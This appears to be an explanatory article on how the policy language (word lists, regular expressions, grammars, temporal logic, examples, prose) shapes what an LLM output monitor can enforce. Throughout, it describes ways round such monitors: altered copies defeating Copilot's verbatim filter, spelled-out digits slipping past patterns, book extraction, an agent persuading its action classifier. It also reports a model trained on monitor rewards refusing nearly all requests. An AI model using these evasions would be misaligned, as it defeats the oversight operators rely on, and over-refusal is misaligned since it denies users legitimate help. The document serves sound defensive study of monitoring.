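# How the choice of policy language shapes what an output monitor can enforce

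## What an output monitor is and how its policy can be written

An output monitor is a program that inspects what a language model writes or does and can block, stop or change it. Developers monitor the models they deploy because people can still persuade a safety-trained model to break its rules, and because the company that runs the model may be held responsible for its output. A 2024 ruling held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents the case as a cautionary tale for firms adopting the technology.

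A monitor's policy is the rule it applies, and the policy language is the form in which that rule is given to the monitor. Forms in use include a list of banned words, a grammar that defines every acceptable reply, a formula in a logic with a fixed meaning, a few thousand labelled examples, and a page of ordinary prose. A bank may know what its assistant must not do and still find that the language it picked can't express it, or that the monitor applies the rule in a way nobody at the bank expected.

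### Where a monitor sits and what it inspects

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor sits between the model and the user. It checks the complete reply, usually along with the conversation so far, and then releases or blocks it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, the mainstream open-source monitors of the time all worked on complete replies. Waiting for the complete reply gives the monitor the most information, but the user sees nothing until the whole reply has been written and checked.

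Most chat products show text as the model produces it, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and a monitor can check each token as it appears. *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines this task. At each step, the monitor receives the user's request, the tokens already written and the newest token, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). It cannot see the tokens still to come. If a bank's assistant has so far written "The number is 447", those digits could be the start of an account number, a telephone number or a reference code, and the monitor must return its judgement and action without knowing which.

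An operator can recover some of the missing context by holding text back. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running hosted models. In the default mode, the monitor buffers one or more chunks of the reply and scans them before the user gets them, which adds a delay. In the other mode, the user gets the chunks immediately while the monitor scans them in the background. If the monitor finds a violation, it cuts off the rest of the reply, but the user may have already read the offending part. Bedrock does not offer masking of sensitive information in this second mode, presumably because the text has already been sent.

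Judging a reply before it is finished need not reduce performance much. The Qwen team reported that the streaming version of its monitor performed only modestly worse than the version that reads whole replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate system at Anthropic that checks the reply in batches of tokens during generation. Each check also covers the user's side of the conversation, because some replies look harmless without the request they answer.

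Actions are the third thing a monitor can inspect. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, query databases or send messages. Each tool call is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, and a monitor can hold the request before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor, for a programming agent. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the user's project. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and may try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the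 system brings in a human.

An output monitor can judge only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight system designs, ranging from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A gateway, which relays the agent's requests to its tools, can inspect their full content, but in its basic form it is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. A kernel-level monitor observes nearly everything but records no content. For a bank, it could show that the agent opened a connection, but not whether an account number was sent over it. Toyoda and colleagues tested four of the paths on running systems; their other results come from analysing the designs.

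What an agent says can also differ from what it does. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested telephone agents that play a fictional bank's card representative in *VAmoS Bench*. They point out that a transcript can contain "your card is frozen" when the agent never called the tool that freezes cards. An agent can also make the right change in the database while giving protected information to the caller. Their grader therefore uses one combined record of what both sides said, which tools the agent called and what the tools returned.

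### Policies, misses and false blocks

A policy divides everything the monitor might inspect into permitted and forbidden. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set *B* of forbidden output strings; every other string is permitted. The monitor is a computable function *F*(*u*, *w*) that takes a prompt *u* and an output *w* and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. For a policy on actions, the members of the set are sequences of actions, and a forbidden sequence stays forbidden however it continues. For example, if an agent violates a policy by sending a customer's file to a stranger, no later action can undo the violation.

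For many rules, the monitor has to classify the whole record, not just the last reply. For example, whether "Your account number is 4471902835" is a breach depends on whether the account's owner or a stranger is asking.

A miss is a forbidden output that the monitor lets through (*w* is in *B* and *F* returns 0). A false block is a permitted output that the monitor stops (*w* is outside *B* and *F* returns 1). Engineers usually call these false negatives and false positives. Amer and colleagues call a monitor sound if it has no misses, permissive if it has no false blocks, and exact if it has neither. A monitor is exact only relative to the rule as written.

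A monitor can easily avoid either error if it is free to make the other. Blocking every reply prevents any leak of an account number but leaves customers without answers, while passing every reply never wrongly blocks an answer but has the same effect as having no monitor. Schneider made a related point about computer security in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000): a monitor that can only halt a program never violates its policy by blocking more than it has to, so a policy that permits nothing would technically satisfy every such requirement.

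The Qwen team met the same problem when they rewarded a small model only for replies that their monitor classified as safe. The share of replies that an independent classifier rated safe rose from 64.7 to 100 percent, but the share of requests the model refused rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. Most of the test requests were harmful, so many of those refusals were defensible. But when the team changed the reward to count helpfulness and penalise refusal, 98.1 percent of replies were rated safe with only 5.3 percent refusals, so most of the earlier refusals had added little safety.

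In working monitors, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. The classifier in Anthropic's programming agent has a fast first stage that is told to err toward blocking. Alone, this stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. With both stages running, false blocks fell to 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls, but misses rose to 17 percent of real cases in which the agent had overstepped (about nine of only 52).

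Suppose a bank's monitor had these same rates, and its assistant wrote 100,000 replies a day, ten of which broke the rule. The monitor would let through about two of the ten and stop about 400 harmless replies, so nearly every block would be false. This is why Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the share of all real traffic that their system flags, which is 0.05 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. False blocks cannot exceed that share, but it doesn't measure how many violations the system misses.

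How much a miss rate matters also depends on what would be used instead of the monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their routine approval prompts. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

### One rule in five forms

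Suppose a bank has a rule that its chat assistant must not reveal a customer's account number to anyone except that customer, once verified.

Rules of this kind are common in researchers' test policies for banking agents. The representative in Meyer and colleagues' benchmark must read nothing back until the caller's details match, "not a card's status, not a name on file, nothing". The bank policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to authenticate the user first, then lets it discuss that user's own accounts but never disclose another client's data. Such a policy can also be spread across many documents, as in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), where 698 documents cover a fictional financial firm's products and procedures, including identity checks.

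The exception for the verified customer is as much a part of the rule as the prohibition, so a monitor that withholds the number from its verified owner has made a false block. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instructs its graders that sharing personal data with customers about their own accounts is "allowed and expected".

Assume that the bank's account numbers have ten digits. The rule might then reach the monitor in any of these forms:

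| Policy language | The bank's rule |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Block any reply that matches `[0-9]{10}`, that is, ten digits in a row. |
| Reply format | Allow only replies built from approved templates, in which an account may appear only as "account ending in" and four digits. |
| Temporal rule | For every customer *c*: (¬reveal*_c* U verified*_c*) ∨ □¬reveal*_c* |
| Labelled examples | "Gives the number to a caller who supplied only a name: forbidden. Gives the number to its owner after the identity check: permitted." And so on, for some thousands of conversations. |
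| Prose | "Never give a customer's account number, or anything from which someone could work it out, to anyone but that customer, and give it to the customer only after the identity check." |

The temporal rule is in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about the order of events. The sign ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". The formula means that either the assistant does not reveal *c*'s number until the person in the conversation has passed the check as *c*, or it never reveals the number. Alamdari and colleagues propose LTL for rules of this sort, with three possible verdicts on a conversation in progress: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. The verdict is "neither yet" if nobody has passed the check and no number has come up. The formula does not specify how to detect the events "reveal" and "verified", so a separate component, the labeller,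 has to decide from the text and the tool calls when each has happened.

The forms also differ in how much of the set *B* they spell out. The pattern describes the forbidden replies, while the reply format describes the permitted ones and forbids the rest. The examples label a few thousand cases, and a model trained on them classifies all others. With the prose, the model that reads it classifies every case. The five lines do not forbid exactly the same replies, although a bank employee might call any of them "the account number rule".

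### Three questions about a policy

When an output monitor lets an account number through, the fault may be in any of three places, which people often confuse when they argue about policy languages.

One possibility is that the language could not express the rule. Schneider noted that security policies have traditionally been written in terms of operating system operations, which are coarse, so a policy often only approximates what its writers want. His example policy forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. If the goal is to keep one confidential file from leaking, this policy also blocks every harmless message sent after the program has read only harmless files.

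A monitor can also fail by misapplying a rule that its policy language did express. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its programming agent, the classifier recognised the dangerous action, such as a deletion, but took an earlier remark by the user as consent to it, even though its instructions said that consent must cover the action itself. This kind of error rarely occurs when the policy is a pattern, since matching ten digits is mechanical. At the other extreme, Amer and colleagues prove that there are policies no program can enforce exactly if the model can produce every possible text.

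Or the monitor may have applied the rule correctly, but the rule did not capture what its writers wanted. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against logical rules, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because rules that always give the same verdict on the same facts may still be incomplete. The bank's rule has such a gap. Meyer and colleagues found that agents that rightly refused to act for an unverified caller would still tell the caller which identity detail was wrong. That reply contains no account number, so a monitor that enforced the bank's rule as written would pass it, and an impostor could correct the detail and try again.

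A single error rate can hide which of these went wrong. The Qwen team compared monitors across several public test sets and found that WildGuard-7B agreed well with the labels in one set but looked far too strict on another, because the people who labelled the two sets had different rules in mind. To address this, the team added a third label, "controversial", which each operator can count as forbidden or permitted. Anthropic's 17 percent has a similar ambiguity. The test cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the figure measures the monitor against what people wanted. The cause became clear only from reading the individual misses, which were mostly due to how the classifier applied its instructions.

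Four properties of a policy language bear on these questions. Expressiveness is the range of rules the language can state. Fit to intention is how closely the outputs a written rule forbids match those its authors meant to forbid. Robustness is how well enforcement holds up when people try to make the monitor miss violations, as an impostor at the bank would. Auditability is how much someone outside the project can check. For example, a bank regulator with the policy and the logs might be able to work out which replies the monitor should have stopped and whether it stopped them.

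## The case for word lists and patterns

Word lists and patterns are lexical rules, which forbid a text based only on the characters in it. This limits what they can forbid, but it also gives them most of their advantages. Anyone who can read the list knows the whole rule. The monitor returns the same verdict on the same text every time and can show exactly which characters caused a block. Checking a reply takes time proportional to its length, and a developer can add an entry within minutes of a complaint. Because the monitor doesn't interpret the text, an attacker can't change the verdict by adding an argument and has to change the forbidden characters instead.

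### How a pattern works

Engineers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings. Ordinary letters stand for themselves, so `overdraft` matches that word. `[0-9]` matches any one digit, `{10}` repeats the item before it ten times, and `?` makes the item before it optional. The pattern `[0-9]{10}` therefore matches all of the bank's ten-digit account numbers.

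To apply the pattern, a program can convert it into a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and character. The automaton for `[0-9]{8}` needs nine states, numbered 0 to 8, where the number records how many digits in a row the machine has just read. It starts in state 0. Each digit moves it up by one and any other character sends it back to 0. If it reaches state 8, the monitor blocks the reply. Suppose the assistant writes "Ref 2: 44719028":

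| Character read | R | e | f | space | 2 | : | space | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The machine stores only its current state as it reads the text, so it makes one table lookup per character. A programmer can merge a thousand banned phrases into a single automaton, which will have many more states but still make one lookup per character. Amer and colleagues accordingly count banned phrasings among the policies that a monitor can enforce exactly. Python and several other languages don't guarantee this speed, because they match patterns by trial and error instead of using an automaton. A carelessly written pattern can then take exponentially long on some texts.

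An automaton suits streamed replies because it never needs to look ahead, but in the example it reaches state 8 only at the last digit. A user who sees each character immediately would by then have seven of the eight digits, leaving ten possibilities for the last. To prevent this, the bank would have to hold back each run of digits until the run ends.

The automaton applies the pattern without error, but it produces both false positives and false negatives when judged by what the bank wants. The monitor blocks "Your statement of 20261206 is ready", although the number is a date, 6 December 2026. It allows "Your number is four four seven one nine oh two eight" because the spelled-out digits never take the automaton out of state 0, and it allows "4471 9028" because the space resets the count.

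The bank can fix some of this, but each fix creates new errors. The pattern `[0-9]([ -]?[0-9]){7}` allows a space or hyphen between digits and so catches "4471 9028", but it also blocks "2026-12-06", which the original pattern let through. Or the bank could exempt anything that reads as a date between 1900 and 2099. Such dates make up 73,049 of the 100 million eight-digit strings, so if the bank assigns account numbers at random, about seven accounts in every 10,000 would lose their protection. Many banks might accept that, and they could at least calculate the figure before deciding.

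### What patterns can and cannot express

Patterns can describe fixed strings and formats, and can account for some context. Amer and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids a word unless a second word immediately follows it. The bank could use such a rule to forbid "guaranteed" except in the product name "Guaranteed Saver". After reading "guaranteed", the automaton enters a state in which it checks whether the next word is "Saver".

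Word lists and patterns can't check nesting of unlimited depth, because the finite automata that implement them have a fixed number of states. Checking that every opening bracket has a closing partner requires tracking how many brackets are still open. An automaton with 100 states can't distinguish 101 different counts, so two texts with different numbers of open brackets must lead to the same state. From then on, the automaton treats them alike, even though a given number of closing brackets completes only one of them. This matters for tool calls, whose arguments can contain lists inside lists. If the operator caps the depth, a finite automaton can check the nesting, though it may be large.

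Patterns also can't capture meaning. An assistant can reveal the number as "forty-four million, seven hundred nineteen thousand and twenty-eight", or split it across two sentences. The bank can write a pattern for any phrasing it has thought of, but there will always be phrasings it hasn't.

A monitor that applies a pattern to the reply alone cannot tell the account's owner from a stranger, so it must block the number for both or for neither. The bank's login system could write a line such as "identity check passed" into the record for a pattern to match, but the rule would then be only as reliable as the login system.

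### Where the pattern and the intention nearly coincide

Lexical rules work best when the operator wants to protect the characters themselves, as with access keys. Many online services issue keys that consist of a fixed prefix and a fixed number of random characters. Ordinary prose almost never contains such a string, so false blocks are rare. A model that leaks a key by accident will probably leak it in its usual form.

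A list can also cover known identifiers. The bank could replace `[0-9]{8}` with a list of the account numbers it has issued. If it had issued two million, an unrelated string of eight digits would match the list about 2 percent of the time, whereas it would always match the pattern. But the list would be confidential, so the bank could no longer show its rule to everyone.

Text matching also looks well suited to catching verbatim copying. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has a filter for this. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) described it as an option to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring whitespace. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested how much protection such a rule gives.

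GitHub had not published its exact method, so Ippolito and colleagues also built a stricter filter. Before the model emits each token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list. If so, the model must choose another token. They compiled the list from the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, and kept only sequences that occurred at least ten times. They stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure, which took up 1.6 gigabytes. This structure never misses a listed sequence but occasionally reports a false match, so the monitor sometimes blocks sequences that aren't on the list. They found no loss in the model's performance on other tasks.

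The filter worked as specified, but models still reproduced their training data. If a filter blocks ten matching tokens in a row, a model can pass it by changing one token in every ten. The models misspelled a word, altered the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised text. Copilot's filter had the same weakness. When Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, it correctly withheld the rest. When they put a comment sign before each line or changed the variable names to French, Copilot produced the whole function.

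None of these near-copies broke the rule as written, but the rule was narrower than its purpose. A rights holder is unlikely to be satisfied that copied code now has French variable names. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that blocking exact copies is necessary but not sufficient. They were also wary of the obvious alternative, a similarity threshold. Their own threshold found up to twice as much memorised text as exact matching did, but they thought it could both miss memorised text and flag text that was not memorised.

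GitHub has since loosened the match. According to its current documentation, the filter compares a suggestion, together with its surrounding code (about 150 characters), with public code on GitHub. It withholds "a match, or a near match", but GitHub does not define "near". Users can also choose to see matching suggestions along with their sources and licences. GitHub says that less than 1 percent of suggestions typically match, and that it refreshes its index only every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. GitHub also promised business customers legal protection if they kept the filter on. Such a promise is easier to write into a contract when it depends on a setting that is either on or off than when it depends on a judgement about originality.

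Copyrighted books can still get past the safeguards on commercial models. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted long, near-verbatim passages from such models, though most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

### When a word stands in for a meaning

Lexical rules do worse when the listed word is only a sign of what the operator objects to. The C4 corpus, a collection of English web pages used to train several large language models, including T5, gives unusually good evidence of this. Its makers discarded any page containing a word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. They were filtering training data rather than a model's replies, but the rule was of the same kind.

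Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents and about a fifth of the text. The removed documents were longer than average, which is expected because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31 percent of the documents fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list contains "sex", a word that health pages can hardly avoid. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages mentioning sexual orientation. In a sample checked by hand, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the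 removals in that sample therefore served the filter's purpose.

The list also affected some writers far more than others. It removed 42 percent of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent for White-aligned English. Part of this gap may come from the classifier, which learned dialects from tweets and could be relying on some of the words the list forbids. But Dodge and colleagues also point to the rule itself as a cause, because some listed slurs are less offensive when members of the group use them, and a list applies regardless of who is writing. A list also misses hateful text that contains no listed word. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using such lists to build training sets.

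*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a later multilingual corpus, *OSCAR 22.01*, which bases its adult-content filter on a list of about 3.7 million website addresses instead of on individual words. People and automated tools update the list two or three times a week. This filter doesn't remove a medical page because of one word, but the list includes some social networks, so it may still affect harmless posts there.

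In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Others soon found that "Brian Hood", "Jonathan Turley", "Jonathan Zittrain", "David Faber" and "Guido Scorza" had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the chat product, which did not affect developers using OpenAI's models directly.

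Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first name on the list. He threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had also complained that ChatGPT had invented a harassment scandal about him, though he told reporters that OpenAI never contacted him.

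Months earlier, in a dispute over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had partly explained why a company would block a name when the problem was a false statement. According to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, a report by the Austrian privacy group noyb, OpenAI maintained that it could not correct the date, and that it could block information by name only by blocking everything about the person. noyb's *AI hallucinations* objects that the false information remains in the system even after such a block.

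A name is easy to match, but matching it is a poor way to detect false claims about a person. The filter stopped true statements about Hood along with false ones, and it could not catch a false story that identified him only by the office he held. It also stopped replies about anyone else with a listed name, and Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The filter created a new weakness as well, since an engineer showed that an image with the name in barely legible type could end someone else's chat.

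OpenAI said that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted that block within days. The other names stayed blocked at the time, and a spokesman told The New York Times only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy" (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024). A column in The Highland County Press, apparently from early 2025, still described Turley's name as blocked.

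Some commercial systems still use word lists. Google Cloud lists a match with a "terminology blocklist" as one reason its models may stop writing, with separate codes for sensitive personal information and for reciting existing text. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that a filter clears the content of any reply it blocks.

A developer can learn from the reason code what kind of rule applied, but not which word triggered it. In a forum post titled *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`?*, a developer transcribing legal documents on sensitive matters reported that the blocklist kept stopping Google's Gemini model, even with every adjustable safety setting turned off. The developer asked where to find the forbidden terms and whether the model could mask them and continue. A simple rule is easy to inspect only for people allowed to see it. ChatGPT's users also had to discover the blocked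 names by trial and error.

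## The case for grammars that limit what can be generated

A word list blocks only the phrases on it, so a phrasing that its writers didn't foresee gets through. A grammar defines the permitted outputs, and the monitor applies it while the model is writing, removing at each step every token that would lead outside them. The monitor doesn't have to detect forbidden replies afterwards, because the model can't produce them. Even a prompt that would otherwise make the model far more likely to reveal an account number can't make it do so if no permitted reply contains one.

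The method also needs no retraining and no examples of attacks. Commercial providers already let customers restrict a model's output to JSON, a standard data format, or to a custom grammar (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025, *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*). Customers usually do this so that other software can read the output, but the same mechanism can enforce a policy.

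### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar has four parts: terminals, which are the pieces of finished text; nonterminals, which are placeholders; productions, which say what may replace each placeholder; and a start symbol. A text belongs to the grammar's language if someone can reach it from the start symbol by applying productions until no placeholders remain. Here is a small grammar for the bank's assistant, with terminals in quotation marks and "|" meaning "or":

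```
reply   → balance | card | refusal
balance → "The balance of your " account " is £" amount "."
card    → "The new card for your " account " is on its way."
refusal → "I can't help with that here. Please call the bank."
account → "account ending in " digit digit digit digit
amount  → digit | digit amount
digit   → "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

Starting from `reply`, choosing `card`, expanding `account` and picking four digits produces "The new card for your account ending in 2835 is on its way."

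A finite automaton could check this grammar too. Context-free grammars are needed when a placeholder can contain itself with text on both sides, as in `list → "[" list "]" | "x"`, because this allows unlimited nesting, which patterns can't check. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can check such a rule. It adds a symbol to the stack at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket, so it can handle any depth of nesting.

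### Constrained decoding, step by step

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding intervenes before the choice of token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives an early account of the procedure for grammars:

1. A parser reads the text so far and works out its position in the grammar.
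2. For each token, the parser checks whether the text plus that token could still grow into a complete valid output.
3. The decoder masks the tokens that fail, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the rest, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to one.
5. It samples a token from the result and returns to the first step. The model can end its reply only when the text is complete.

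Suppose the bank's model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "Your", 0.3 to "The" and 0.1 to "I" as the first token of a reply. No reply in the grammar begins with "Your", so the decoder masks it and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. In general, the decoder samples each token *t* in *V* with probability *p*(*t*) / Σ*_v*∈*V* *p*(*v*), where *p* is the model's distribution and *V* is the set of tokens that pass the check.

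The second step is the hard one to implement, because a model's tokens rarely line up with the terminals of a grammar. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, give an example with two terminals, where B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s and C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s. The single token "aba" completes a B and starts another terminal that could be either B or C. Their tool builds a table in advance that lists, for each token and each partly read terminal, the sequences of terminals that could result. It builds this table about 18 times faster than earlier work, and then needs 5 to 32 milliseconds per token while the model writes. They also found bugs in existing tools, some of which masked valid tokens or never finished preparing a simple grammar, so the guarantee depends on the implementation as well as the grammar.

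### What the decoder should guarantee

A constrained decoder is sound if every output it completes fits the grammar, and complete if it can produce every output that fits. If the grammar is the written policy, an unsound decoder can complete outputs the policy forbids, which count as misses. An incomplete decoder can't produce some replies the policy permits, which is a kind of false block.

Developers also want the decoder to be minimally invasive, changing the model's choice only where that choice would break the grammar. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, built such a decoder for game scripts at Netflix. It samples from the model's ordinary distribution and tries another token only if the first is invalid. Modern models mostly write valid code, so the decoder usually changes nothing. In their setting, where the constraint keeps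 changing, this approach also ran more than three times as fast as compiling a mask.

Leaving valid tokens alone at every step still doesn't preserve the model's preferences among whole replies.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to A as the first token and 0.1 to B. Without constraints, it would go on to produce a valid output 10 percent of the time after A and every time after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the decoder masks neither and picks A 90 percent of the time.

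Now suppose the model writes freely and the operator keeps only the valid outputs. Valid outputs beginning with A have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and those beginning with B have 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Among valid outputs, A's share is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47 percent. Local masking nearly doubles that share because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

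*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the correct rule. Let *h* be the probability that the model, generating without constraints from a given point, ends with a valid output. The decoder should multiply each token's probability by the value of *h* after the token divided by its value before the token. For A this gives 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.19, the same 47 percent. Nobody can compute *h* exactly for a large model and a typical grammar, because that requires summing over every possible continuation.

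The error can build up over a reply. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives how masking changes the relative probability of two valid outputs. Each output's probability is in effect divided, at every step, by the share of probability that the mask left in place, so an output gains most at the steps where the mask removed most of the probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar of five-digit binary strings in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, which leaves 17 valid strings. A model that gives all 32 five-digit strings equal probability should, when limited to the valid ones, write 00000 one time in 17. Under masking it does so half the time, because the mask removes half the probability at each of the last four steps, which raises the string's probability from 1/32 to 1/32 × 2⁴ = 1/2.

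This distortion never lets a forbidden output through, but it can make the permitted ones worse. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model would otherwise describe something as a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar allows neither word. The decoder picks the most likely permitted word, "real", and the model then writes "real disaster", even though the grammar allowed "major success".

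### Remedies for the distortion

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this gives the right distribution but sets no limit on the number of attempts. In the example with A and B, 19 percent of attempts succeed, so a valid reply takes about five attempts on average. With a stricter grammar, it could take thousands.

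Other methods start from masked outputs and correct them. ASAp records dead ends and lowers the probability of returning to them, sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial outputs and resamples it, and Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises a complete output. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) reports that all three converge to the correct distribution, but this requires extra computation on every request.

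Özgü and colleagues instead estimate *h* in advance. They let the model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and note which are valid. They then train a small predictor, called SHIM, on the parser's internal state and the candidate next token. On 14 grammars for formulas over binary numbers, SHIM's distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than plain masking's, measured by KL divergence. The simpler of its two full versions took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp's distribution was the furthest from the correct one, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 samples per grammar because it was so slow, so the comparison shows how it performs with few samples. SHIM's results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking came closest to the correct distribution on one.

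GrammarRL changes the model itself. For each training input, the model generates three outputs under the grammar, and beam search, which follows several likely candidates at once, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. The reconstruction score discourages bland outputs that are probable because they contain little information. Neither score needs human labels. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group.

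Tuccio and colleagues tested this on translation into written sign-language notation, classification of scientific papers and extraction of names, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with always taking the most likely permitted token, GrammarRL improved scores by 9.8 points on average. It matched or beat beam search on two of the three tasks while generating only one output. Training on a single score sometimes made results worse. In name extraction, the largest model's score fell from 0.752 to 0.597 when it was trained only on the reconstruction score.

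GrammarRL is meant to improve outputs rather than match the model's original distribution, so it complements SHIM more than it competes with it. But each new grammar requires new training, so a bank that rewrites its templates every month might prefer SHIM, whose predictor takes at most five minutes to fit once the samples exist.

### Running out of tokens

Operators usually cap the number of tokens in a reply, so a reply may be cut off before it becomes valid. Masking permits another opening bracket as long as some valid ending exists, even if that ending would exceed the cap. A model can therefore keep opening lists until it reaches the cap, leaving a fragment that no parser accepts.

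Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, address this with distance-guided decoding. Before any request arrives, their program computes how many tokens the shortest valid ending needs from each position in the grammar, including the contents of the stack up to a set height. If *K* tokens remain, the decoder discards any token after which the shortest known ending would need more than *K* − 1. Suppose the model has written `{"payments": [[[` and has five tokens left, with each closing bracket taking one token. Closing everything takes four. Another opening bracket would leave four tokens for five closing brackets, so the decoder discards it. The decoder also favours tokens that move the output closer to a valid ending, and it tracks several candidate outputs at once.

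If the program finds at the start that an ending fits within the token limit, the decoder always returns a valid output. Otherwise it reports that it cannot guarantee one. Collura and colleagues gave three models 100 JSON tasks and a limit of 120 tokens. Five existing constrained decoders produced parsable JSON 88 to 96 percent of the time, and their own decoder did so every time. Raising the limit to as many as 4,096 tokens barely helped the existing decoders match the required structure, because nothing made them stop opening new lists.

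On database queries, the smallest model gave correct results 46 percent of the time without constraints, 40 percent with an existing masking tool and 52 percent with distance guidance. Most of that gain came from keeping several candidates. On JSON, the method took about 2.5 to 3.6 times as long as the fastest existing constrained decoder, depending on the model. Preparing the grammar for database queries took 3 hours 40 minutes, but this only has to be done once.

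A similar problem arises in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in any order. Mündler and colleagues check whether some text could fill the gaps, but they let each gap hold any number of tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* that a C `for` loop with one blank between its parentheses passes this check, although it needs two semicolons there, which usually take two tokens. Their decoder fills the blanks with samples from the model's predictions and accepts a new token only if a parser approves at least one filled version. In a trial with ten samples, it recognised 97 to 98 percent of partial programs that could still be completed, so it would wrongly block the other 2 to 3 percent.

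### What the bank's grammar guarantees

The small grammar above is unsafe because `amount` can be any length. "The balance of your account ending in 2835 is £4471902835." is a valid reply, and it contains the whole account number. The bank can fix this by limiting amounts to six digits. No reply can then contain ten digits in a row, whatever anyone says to the model.

The account number could still leak in pieces, because the grammar doesn't require the four digits after "ending in" to be the last four. The model could reveal all ten digits over three replies. A safer design lets the model choose only the template and has the bank's software fill in the figures. The grammar then contains no digits, so the model can't spell out an account number in its replies.

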